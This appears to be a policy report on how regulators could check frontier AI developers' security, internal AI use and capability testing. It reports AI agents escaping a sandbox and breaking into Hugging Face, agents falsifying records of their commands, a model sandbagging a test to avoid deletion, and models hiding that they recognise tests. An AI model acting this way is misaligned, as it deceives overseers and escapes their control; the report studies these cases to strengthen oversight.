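The ratings in the last column are the researchers' judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to say which approach worked best. Their evidence on whether companies followed the rules is stronger. The Defense Department used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until a 2019 audit found that some lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. American health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessments at first. When they began auditing, they found that many organizations lacked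 basic safeguards for patients' records.

Outside checks have also failed. Companies that handle card payments use automated scanners to look for weaknesses, but independent researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so some companies received certificates despite serious security problems. The government did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them.

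Mitch and colleagues interviewed people who disagreed about how detailed the rules should be. One security manager liked detailed rules because they were easy to understand and follow, but others found them too rigid. For instance, a rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for a single laboratory in the middle of a university campus. A rule that only authorized people may reach the chemicals would suit the laboratory better, but someone would then have to judge whether its locks and guards were good enough.

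That kind of judgment is hard to provide for a large industry. The American health rules cover more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had just 60 investigators to enforce them. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of developers to examine.

### Existence, operation and effectiveness

A control can exist without anyone using it, and people can use it every day without it stopping a capable attacker. A regulator therefore needs different methods to check whether a control exists, whether people use it, and whether it would stop such an attacker.

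A company can show that a control exists by filling out a form and attaching evidence. For example, it can show that it has dual authorization by attaching the approval system settings that require two people to approve any copying of the weights.

An inspector needs records to find out whether staff follow the rule every day. Suppose staff copied, moved or changed weights 2,000 times last quarter, and 40 of those operations had only one approval because someone had used an emergency override. The company's form would still be accurate. An inspector who checked 50 operations at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one violation, and checking 150 would raise that chance to about 96 percent.

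Software could check all 2,000 approvals, but an engineer who bypassed the approval system would leave no trace in it. The inspector should therefore start with the storage system's log and check that each operation has a matching approval. Some controls leave records that are harder to interpret. If the insider-threat team opened no cases last quarter, there may have been no threats, or the team may not have been looking for them.

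Even a company whose staff followed every rule could have its weights stolen. RAND's list of attacks includes finding an extra, less secure copy of the data. If a researcher once left a copy of the weights on an old test server, a thief could take it from there despite the rules protecting the main copy. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

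The best way to discover such gaps is to have skilled people try to steal the weights. The industry's own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on basic security practices, lists simulated attacks separately from regular assessments of controls. RAND includes such tests in its lists from SL2 upward, and at SL3 it calls for an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the company's designs and code. A form can show that a company hired such a team, but the regulator would have to read the team's findings to learn whether the defenses held.

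A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attackers at SL5 as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No test team will have those resources. Giving testers inside knowledge makes up for some of the difference, because they can skip the months a real attacker would spend learning how the systems work. Even so, a test can show only that the defenses withstood a particular team for a particular time. A company that has every control on a list for SL5 has not shown that it could stop a determined state. According to SecurityWeek, RAND considered it infeasible in 2024 to protect any model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers.

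### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have to pass live security tests called force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attacking force tries to reach a target inside the plant while the guards try to stop it. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three.

The NRC combines the exercises with other inspections. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes how resident inspectors watch daily security work, while regional inspectors examine a sample of activities such as access control, equipment testing and training. The mock attack tests all of a plant's security at once. It can reveal weaknesses that the other inspections miss, because a plant could follow its security plan and do well in regular inspections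 yet have guards who would fail to stop an attack.

In April 2026, as part of a wider reform of nuclear inspections, the NRC's commissioners voted to let the plants' operators lead the exercises by 2028, while the NRC observes. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) quotes Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, who expects more realistic attacks because operators know their plants better than the agency does. Operators will help plan the attack, including how the attackers break in, but the NRC will still choose the target and approve the scenario.

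The industry had wanted something like this for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* describes an earlier proposal to let plants run their own exercises, which would have reduced the NRC to "a mere observer". The danger is that operators will plan attacks their guards can stop. The NRC chooses the target, which makes this harder, but an operator could still send the attackers toward its best-defended door, and the NRC official reviewing the plan might not know the plant well enough to notice.

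The NRC will also stop labeling exercises as effective or ineffective. Groom argues that the labels made both sides care too much about who won, and that both will learn more without the labels. Dropping them fits well with letting operators lead, since an operator has less reason to plan an easy attack if the result isn't graded. But the labels also make trends visible. For example, they would show a fall from 28 effective exercises out of 30 one year to 22 the next. The NRC could keep some of this information by recording how far the attackers got and how long the guards took to respond.

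The number of exercises matters too. The NRC's staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, but after 2028 they will observe only one. A plant whose guards could stop only half of all attacks would have a 25 percent chance of getting through two independent exercises without a failure, and a 50 percent chance of getting through one.

An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way. The developer's engineers know where the weights are and how people access them, so they should help plan the attack. But the regulator should choose the target, and an independent team should carry out the attack. That team should be allowed to depart from the plan if it finds an easier way in.

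### AI agents with their own permissions

Most of these controls are meant for people, but AI agents inside a company now also have access to its systems. An agent that edits code or runs experiments needs permission to open files, use tools and start jobs. Thiergart and colleagues regard a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defenses against states to also work against such a model, but their first draft has no controls specifically for it.

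Charnock and colleagues describe what a company can restrict: the tools, websites, data and computing power an agent can use, the actions it can take, and its credentials (the digital keys that let it into other systems). They recommend giving each agent only what its task requires. A form can record all of these restrictions, as in this entry for an invented agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Fix errors in the training code |
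| Tools and websites | Code editor, test program, two documentation sites |
| Permitted actions | Read the code, edit files in one shared folder, run tests |
| Credentials | One key to the code store, valid for eight hours |
| Data and computing | Training code, four chips |
| Sandbox | Yes, with software downloads through one approved server |
| Approved by | Head of the training team, October 3 |

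A sandbox is a closed environment that is supposed to keep an agent from reaching anything outside it. A company that starts thousands of agents a day could fill in one entry for each type of agent instead of one for each agent. The regulator would also have to define "sandbox" precisely, because companies use sandboxes differently. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic puts only some of its internal agents in sandboxes, while OpenAI requires isolation for any work that runs untrusted code, including code written by a model.

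The agent may be able to reach far more than the entry suggests, even if every line in the entry is correct. Suppose the agent can edit the scripts in a shared folder, and a maintenance program with access to the model weights runs every script in that folder each night. The agent can then make the program copy the weights, even though the agent's own list of permissions doesn't mention them. If the company has recorded the permissions of all its programs as well as its agents, software can search for dangerous combinations of permissions that each look harmless.

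Software can't find a chain that depends on a mistake nobody has recorded. Charnock and colleagues report that wrongly configured test environments at Meta and Anthropic gave models access to the internet. The approved download server could also have a flaw, like the one that let OpenAI's models out of their sandbox before the Hugging Face break-in. In such cases, the agent can do more than the form shows, because the form records the setup the company intended.

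Logs can help an inspector check how the limits work from day to day. She can compare the permissions on the form with those agents have used, ask why an agent has a key it never needs, and see who approved any increases. But if no agent has tried to get past a limit, the logs can't show whether it would hold, so someone has to test it in the live system. The result may soon be out of date, because developers keep changing their agents' tools and permissions. A regulator could therefore require a new test whenever a company gives a type of agent access to model weights, the training systems or the controls meant to contain it.

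## How much of a developer's internal AI use can be put into numbers?

AI models do a large part of the work inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). The companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra.

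A model used inside a company may have access to training systems, model weights and safety tests that customers don't have. It also helps to build its successors. If it makes a mistake in the training code or sabotages it, the next model may inherit the flaw. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the company may never notice the flaw, and may have to retrain the model if it does. An evaluation just before release is too late to prevent this.

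### What California requires

When a large developer assesses whether its own use of its frontier models could lead to a catastrophe, SB 53 requires it to summarize the result for California's Office of Emergency Services. The summary is due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't specify what developers should disclose about their internal models. One company might send a single page concluding that the risk is low, while another adds forty pages on what its agents do. An official could not compare the two, or tell from the first how thoroughly the company had looked for risks. The companies may also report on different schedules. Under the EU's Code of Practice,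 companies are asked how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models, but the Code doesn't specify which facts to include either.

### A table of disclosures

To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues drew up a table of questions for developers about every model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, writing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Earlier definitions of internal deployment covered only models that nobody outside the company could use, so they would have excluded a released model that also rewrites the company's training code.

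The questions cover four areas: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Each area includes some questions suited to a form and some suited to an inspector, although Charnock and colleagues don't sort them that way.

| Head | What a form can hold | What someone must ask about on site |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Share of internal computing used by internal models, benchmark scores, relation to released models | How far the models' abilities really differ from those of released ones |
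| Usage | Types of task, how long agents run unattended, share of changes to training code that an expert reviews | Whether the reviewers understand what they approve |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards cover which models, date of the last stress test | Whether the testers seriously tried to defeat the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, number of staff with access, date of the last policy review | Whether staff follow the policy, and what they do when a model breaks it |

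Even the items in the middle column need careful definitions. Charnock and colleagues would let a company report the internal models' share of computing in operations, chip-hours or tokens, averaged over the previous month. Suppose these models write 20 percent of the tokens a company generates for its own use, but each token takes ten times as much computing as one from its other models. Their share is then 20 percent if measured in tokens and 71 percent, or 2 ÷ (2 + 0.8), if measured in operations. Both figures are correct, so the regulator has to choose the unit. It also has to decide which models to compare the internal ones with. At one point Charnock and colleagues compare them with public models, although by their definition a public model can also be an internal one.

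The question about autonomy is whether agents generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs in a week. In 9,900 of them the agent works alone for five minutes, and in the other 100 it works alone for two days. The company could truthfully answer "minutes", even though the two-day runs account for 85 percent of the agents' unattended time. A form should therefore collect the number of runs in each range of lengths and the length of the longest run. A computer can easily produce these figures from the agents' logs.

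Safeguards are harder to report on a standard form. A developer can list its monitoring systems and say it tested whether a model could fool them, but that test could be anything from an afternoon of simple prompts to a month in which skilled engineers retrained a model to evade the monitors. To tell how thorough the test was, an inspector would need to read the test records and ask the engineers what they tried and why they stopped.

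Charnock and colleagues recognize that companies may not want to answer everything at once, so they pick four questions to start with:

- which worrying behaviors the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- which safeguards are in place;
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method.

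Only the last question needs a numerical answer. Companies can easily answer the first three in general terms, which is partly why those questions burden them so little, but general answers are also the hardest to compare.

One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. It leaves the definition of a significant change to future work, but describes one option, which is to require a new report whenever something undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. Usually only the company would know that this had happened.

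It is also uncertain whether companies would answer honestly. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later hold the written report against them, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention. A written record deters lying only if someone has a reasonable chance of discovering the truth, so Charnock and colleagues' argument depends on someone checking the reports.

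### When does a review count as a review?

The share of code changes that a person reviews seems easy to report on a standard form, because the company's code system records who approved each change and the definition should last as long as people still approve changes. But the share doesn't measure the quality of the reviews, so it can stay high even if they become worthless.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a month to its training code, and experts review 95 percent of them. If 30 experts each spend two hours a day on this for 20 working days, they have 1,200 hours for 9,500 changes, or about seven and a half minutes for each. That is enough time to check a spelling correction but probably not a new training method. If AI then doubles the number of changes and the experts still review 95 percent in the same number of hours, they have less than four minutes for each, but the company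 reports the same review rate. A regulator could also ask for the average review time, but that figure could be too high because reviewers can leave a change open while doing something else.

Bodkin and colleagues think something like this is already happening. They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. This is indirect evidence, since reviewers also comment less on code that has fewer faults. A more direct sign is a remark they quote from OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

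One proposal is for independent auditors to question the staff responsible for a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The staff would have to answer without help from AI. Between them, they would need to understand the design and the code's behavior thoroughly and know the main findings well. They would not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain that. If they failed, they would have to pause development of the work, and of any release that depended on it, until they could show that they understood it. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release anything.

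Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, which seems too strong. A manager who can't follow the code can still stop an experiment that uses far too much computing or has an obviously bad purpose. But she can't notice subtle flaws, which are the ones a later model might inherit. Staff could also study for the audit after they learn which piece of work the auditors have chosen. This would matter less than most gaming, because somebody at the company would then understand the code, though only the code the auditors picked.

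The results could go on a form. For example, if auditors examined 40 contributions and staff failed to explain six, an official could compare those numbers from one quarter to the next. But someone still has to ask the questions and grade the answers to produce those numbers.

### Attempts to measure automation

The share of research that AI does is an important part of internal use because it affects how quickly a company's models improve and how much of the work its staff can follow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, including counts of incidents, the distribution of computing, and several that use quite different kinds of evidence.

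| Measure | Where the figure comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | Company accounts | It also rises when a company does a larger training run |
| How researchers spend their time | Software that classifies the activity on their screens | It misses work away from the computer |
| How much faster AI makes the staff | Surveys | People may misjudge their own productivity |
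| Share of AI-written work with defects | Checks on a random sample | Companies may define defects and reviews differently |
| Share of deliberate sabotage that oversight catches | Tests in a copy of the research environment | Real sabotage may look different |

The first of these, computing's share of research spending, is the easiest to standardize. Companies already separate computing from staff costs in their accounts, and tax law defines research spending. But the share also depends on the price of computing. If a company spends $4 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, computing's share is 80 percent. If the price of computing then halves and the company buys the same amount, the share falls to 67 percent, although AI does as much of the work as before. An official would therefore need to know the amount of computing as well as its cost.

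Most of the measures also react late. A company might automate nearly all of its research and still depend on people to choose the overall direction. If AI then took over that remaining task, research might speed up dramatically, but the measures would barely change.

ARI would make some of this reporting compulsory. Developers would file every quarter and within four business days of a material change, under rules modeled on those for American public companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They would report how much of their computing goes to autonomous work in each of four broad categories, and what share of the output a person examined. They could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight. No company would face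 a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, which removes one reason to make the figures look better. A worrying filing could still lead to an examination.

Each filing would also have to report whether human oversight was meaningful. Under ARI's test, people must be able to intervene before an AI system's work enters the wider research process, and they must actually intervene. They must receive no more output than they can properly assess, and have enough information to check that the system is safe. The review procedures must leave them in real control. A form can show how much output each reviewer receives. An inspector would have to find out the rest, for example by asking a reviewer when she last rejected something and what happened next.

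ARI leaves the detailed measurement rules to the regulator, which would have to define "autonomous". OpenAI's experience suggests this will be difficult. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In more than half of those that agents completed successfully over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once. If a researcher corrects an agent once during a long task, one company might count all the computing for that task as autonomous, and another might count none of it.

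### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI already publishes a good deal about its own automation. *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every eight-hour day of human work. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. A November post with the same main title estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

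A company's average success rate for its AI agents depends on which tasks it gives them, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference. If 80 percent of a company's tasks were checks and 20 percent were this kind of coding, the average would be 68 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be 36 percent.

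Spending on agents is easier to measure but even harder to interpret. In mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. In November, the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that top researchers reached $23,000. OpenAI sets these prices, so halving them would halve the reported figure even if the agents did exactly the same work.

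OpenAI acknowledges in its September post that some of its measures, such as the amount of code, are easy to gather but hard to interpret. It thinks success on real tasks could be a more useful measure, though harder to develop. It also wants shared standards and believes the law should require companies to publicly track AI's progress in improving itself.

### Would two companies count alike?

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, and at least collaborates on more than 90 percent. Leading means the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work.

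The 46 and 26 percent figures don't show that OpenAI is more automated, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's covers all its research and development work. OpenAI counts only what agents did without help, while Anthropic's definition allows for corrections. OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

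A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. In one month, a company has 1,000 research tasks that would each take a person two to four hours. Its staff do 400 themselves and give 600 to agents. The agents finish 230 without help and 150 after corrections, and they fail at 120. The outcome of the other 100 is unclear.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
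| Unaided successes, out of tasks with a clear outcome | 230 ÷ 500 | 46% |
| Unaided successes, out of all tasks given to agents | 230 ÷ 600 | 38% |
| Unaided successes, out of all tasks | 230 ÷ 1,000 | 23% |
| All successes, out of tasks with a clear outcome | 380 ÷ 500 | 76% |
| All successes, out of all tasks | 380 ÷ 1,000 | 38% |

The first row is closest to OpenAI's method and the last to Anthropic's. The difference between the first and third rows comes entirely from the choice of tasks to include, and it is as large as the improvement OpenAI reported between March and October.

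OpenAI's improvement is more believable than a comparison between companies, if OpenAI counted the same way in both months. But the tasks may have changed. Researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents get better, which lowers the success rate even as automation increases. The success rate could also rise because researchers have learned which tasks the agents are bad at and stopped assigning them.

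A regulator could get much more comparable figures by prescribing a single method. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work with Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and Anthropic already uses Epoch's scale of automation. The regulator could combine the two in a form, asking developers how much of each activity AI leads, how much it collaborates on, and how much people do alone.

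Someone would still have to classify the work. OpenAI used an AI system to decide whether agents had succeeded, and another company's system might count more tasks as successes. An inspector could regrade a random sample of tasks from each company by the same standard. With 200 tasks and a true success rate of 46 percent, the result would usually be within seven percentage points of that rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish 46 percent from 23 percent, but not from 42 percent.

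### What would a form have shown in July 2026?

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The second embedded assessment came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR and another research organization, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying how the agents had behaved.

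The monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models did not run on the cybersecurity tests in which the incident arose. If OpenAI had filed a quarterly form in early July, covering April to June, it would have shown that agents were doing far more work than at the start of the year. It would probably still have reassured an official who asked whether monitoring had kept up. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1 percent of its traffic went unmonitored, according to the paper on embedded assessments by Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI.

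Coverage can be nearly complete overall and still be missing where it matters most, as in this invented company:

| Activity | Agent runs | Monitored runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and research help | 9,000,000 | 8,999,000 | 99.99% |
| Checks on training runs | 992,000 | 992,000 | 100% |
| Cybersecurity tests | 8,000 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **10,000,000** | **9,991,000** | **99.91%** |

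A company might also leave the tests out of its total if it defines traffic as the everyday work of its coding agents. Asking for coverage by activity, and requiring that the activities add up to everything the agents do, would fix both problems. The need for a row for cybersecurity tests is obvious now, just as the need for a line for boric acid on a reactor form was obvious after Davis-Besse. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

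The form for July to September would have arrived in October, long after the incident, but it would have shown some of the consequences. (SB 53 separately requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.) On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. OpenAI reports that its computing for reinforcement learning then fell sharply, and that it paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. An official who saw the drop would have known to ask about it.

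On August 7, OpenAI further restricted Astra, its strongest model, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. A form that recorded only the total would have shown almost no change, despite the much tighter restrictions on Astra.

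### What the investigators found

METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million entries on a message board. They concluded that one of the agents' main motives was to understand how the test's scoring software worked. That finding suggests further questions, such as whether training had taught the models to care too much about their scores. A form could record that an incident happened, when it began and which model was involved, but nobody would have thought to include a field for this motive.

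They also found that the records were unreliable. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified the record of their commands and results. Another 10 percent or so of the agents' activity was missing because of technical interruptions. If software had filled in a form from these logs, the form would have contained false figures even if no employee had lied. The usual check, comparing the form with the company's records, doesn't work when the agents can change those records.

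The investigation had serious limits of its own. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. They had planned to spend two days on site, but questions about the data and weaknesses in early drafts of their report led to two more visits, for a total of six days.

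Visiting in person helped mainly because the team could ask for more. The team requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited, and asked OpenAI how it had put the data together. But OpenAI had to agree to the extra visits. A team with a fixed deadline and no right to extend it might have had to publish conclusions based on the first set.

### What should evaluators be allowed to see?

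The GovAI paper recommends that embedded assessments cover at least three subjects. The first is whether monitoring of internal agents covers their important activity and catches harmful behavior, and whether a suitable person reviews its warnings in time. The second is the security controls and permissions that limit what agents can do. The third is whether the models remain aligned during training and when the company uses them, meaning that they don't deceive their developers or pursue goals of their own.

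The review of warnings deserves more attention than it has had. METR's account of its work at Anthropic doesn't mention testing this review, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated it. A form could record the number of warnings and the average time until someone looked at them. But a company may filter out most of the warnings before a person sees any, so an evaluator should check whether a sample of the discarded ones were harmless.

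Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This includes access to systems, staff and internal documents. If evaluators ask for something else, the company should provide it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. This rule matters because evaluators often don't know at the start what they will need, as the missing transcripts at OpenAI showed.

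Using all three sources lets evaluators check one against another. Suppose a company's written policy requires an engineer to read every serious warning within an hour, but the warning system's records show that some have waited three days. The engineer explains that she stopped reading one type of warning in May because nearly all of them were false alarms. Evaluators can find the problem by comparing the policy with the records, but they need to talk to the engineer to learn why it happened and whether the company should fix the monitor or hire another engineer.

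Charnock and colleagues propose keeping evaluators at the company continuously, because its agents, tools and monitoring change all the time. Periodic visits are easier to plan, but they leave gaps, and a company that knows the date can prepare. Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with their hosts, so their colleagues who work elsewhere should review their findings. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body, and eventually to the government.

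### Secrecy and cost

Developers worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets. An evaluator working in the office may overhear a conversation about an unreleased model or see a research plan unrelated to her assessment. The GovAI paper suggests giving evaluators company laptops, keeping them away from unrelated projects, logging what they open and checking their notes before they leave. It also suggests a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised.

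These precautions are fairly convincing. The company's own researchers know far more of its secrets than an evaluator would, and they may be able to move straight to a competitor. Working on site can also be safer than testing from outside, since the company doesn't have to send the evaluator access keys over the internet or rely on her organization's network security.

Companies also fear what the evaluators might reveal about them. A court could order evaluators to hand over their notes, just as one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies must bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing would reassure nobody. They suggest letting companies correct factual errors and publish a reply. They also mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings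 come out. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company could then suppress the findings that matter most.

While assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids. This is a good reason to make assessments compulsory for every frontier developer.

The burden on developers seems manageable. They have to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts and find staff to answer their questions, but they do much the same for every new employee. An incident can be a far greater burden. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". An assessment might not have prevented it, but an evaluator would probably have asked early on which tests ran without monitoring.

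The demand on evaluators' time is a bigger obstacle. Few organizations are qualified to do this work, and those that are would have to take people away from research and pre-release model testing. METR has also tried a less demanding method, a detailed questionnaire about companies' model capabilities, internal use and monitoring. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered it for a report published in May 2026, and METR learned things that were not in any public document. Evaluators wrote the questions, so they could change them for the next round. The answers could also help them decide which company to visit first and what to examine there.

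## Can fixed tests catch new capabilities?

Figures on internal use show how much work a company's models do, but not whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier ones couldn't. A regulator can look for such abilities with a capability test. To turn an ability such as hacking into a field on a form, the regulator fixes a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a threshold that triggers action. The table shows an invented example for hacking.

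| Part of the field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 programs, each with a security flaw to find and exploit |
| Scoring rule | Share of attempts that succeed, with six attempts at each task |
| Threshold | 60% |
| Action above the threshold | The developer tells the regulator within five days and restricts access to the model |
| This quarter's result | 52% |

A test like this directly measures what a model can do, whereas training compute is only a proxy for it. Developers that run the test under the same conditions get comparable scores, which the regulator can check by rerunning it. If the regulator repeated all 600 attempts with the same model, chance alone would rarely change the score by more than about four percentage points. Software can score the attempts, so a check takes little staff time.

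This matters more as the number of models grows. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the government, studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An agency that studies so many models needs some results that don't depend on who ran the tests.

A capability test is therefore easy to define and check, and its results are easy to compare. It is harder to keep using the same test for several reporting rounds, and its results can stop tracking the risk once companies, or the models themselves, respond to the test.

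### When every model passes

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its Tier 4 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If a quarterly reporting form had included Tier 4 from the start, it would have collected about five results before the test stopped distinguishing the best models from one another.

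A saturated test still shows that a model has passed, but the regulator can no longer use it to rule out a danger. Suppose the 100 hacking tasks are much easier than a real attack on a power company. A model that fails nearly all of them almost certainly can't carry out the real attack, but a model that solves all of them may or may not be able to. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent, the regulator can either restrict them all or find another way to tell them apart.

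### How hard did the tester try?

A score also depends on elicitation, the work a tester does to get a model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They try several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the main test and check whether the model had enough computing to finish. The process takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that wanted a low score could skip most of this work and still report its result truthfully.

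Test conditions can greatly affect the result. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning before answering. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The older GPT-5, with tools and free to reason, succeeded half the time on METR's software tasks that take people more than two hours. The two sets of tasks are very different, so the restriction explains only part of the gap, but a developer should not be able to choose between such conditions after seeing the threshold.

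The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts at a task, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A hacker can usually tell which attempt worked, so the 89 percent figure may be closer to the real danger.

A regulator can specify the tools, computing budget and number of attempts in the form. But fixed conditions go out of date, and tests that use a scaffold that was good in January may miss much of what a model can do by December. It would be better to ask developers for two scores: one under the fixed conditions, so that officials can compare companies, and the best they could get by any means. An inspector would have to judge the second score, for example by asking how many people worked on it, for how long, and whether they stopped because they had run out of ideas or because the score was getting close to 60 percent.

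### Does the model recognize the test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment test. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

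A model may also recognize a test and not mention it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so a tester who relied on these disclosures would have thought the newer model recognized tests less often.

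A good score is weaker evidence of safety when the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in 98 of 100 tests of whether it will sabotage its monitoring, but recognizes 80 of them as tests. Only the other 20 provide much evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. If both failures were among those 20, its failure rate in real use might be nearer 10 percent than 2 percent. In practice, the regulator can't do this calculation because it doesn't know which tests the model recognized.

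Test awareness distorts tests of ability less, because a model can't solve a hard problem just by knowing that it is being tested. A high score is therefore still evidence of ability, unless the model cheated. A low score is less reliable because the model may have failed on purpose, yet a low score lets a company release its model without further questions. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

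Evaluators can look for this kind of deception. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning during its tests and asked OpenAI a checklist of questions. The reasoning suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the scores were not misleading. Both checks used evidence beyond the scores, but the first relied on model reasoning, which may now reveal less. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, describes an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who they believed was asking. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person,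 but newer ones do not.

### Abilities that nobody listed

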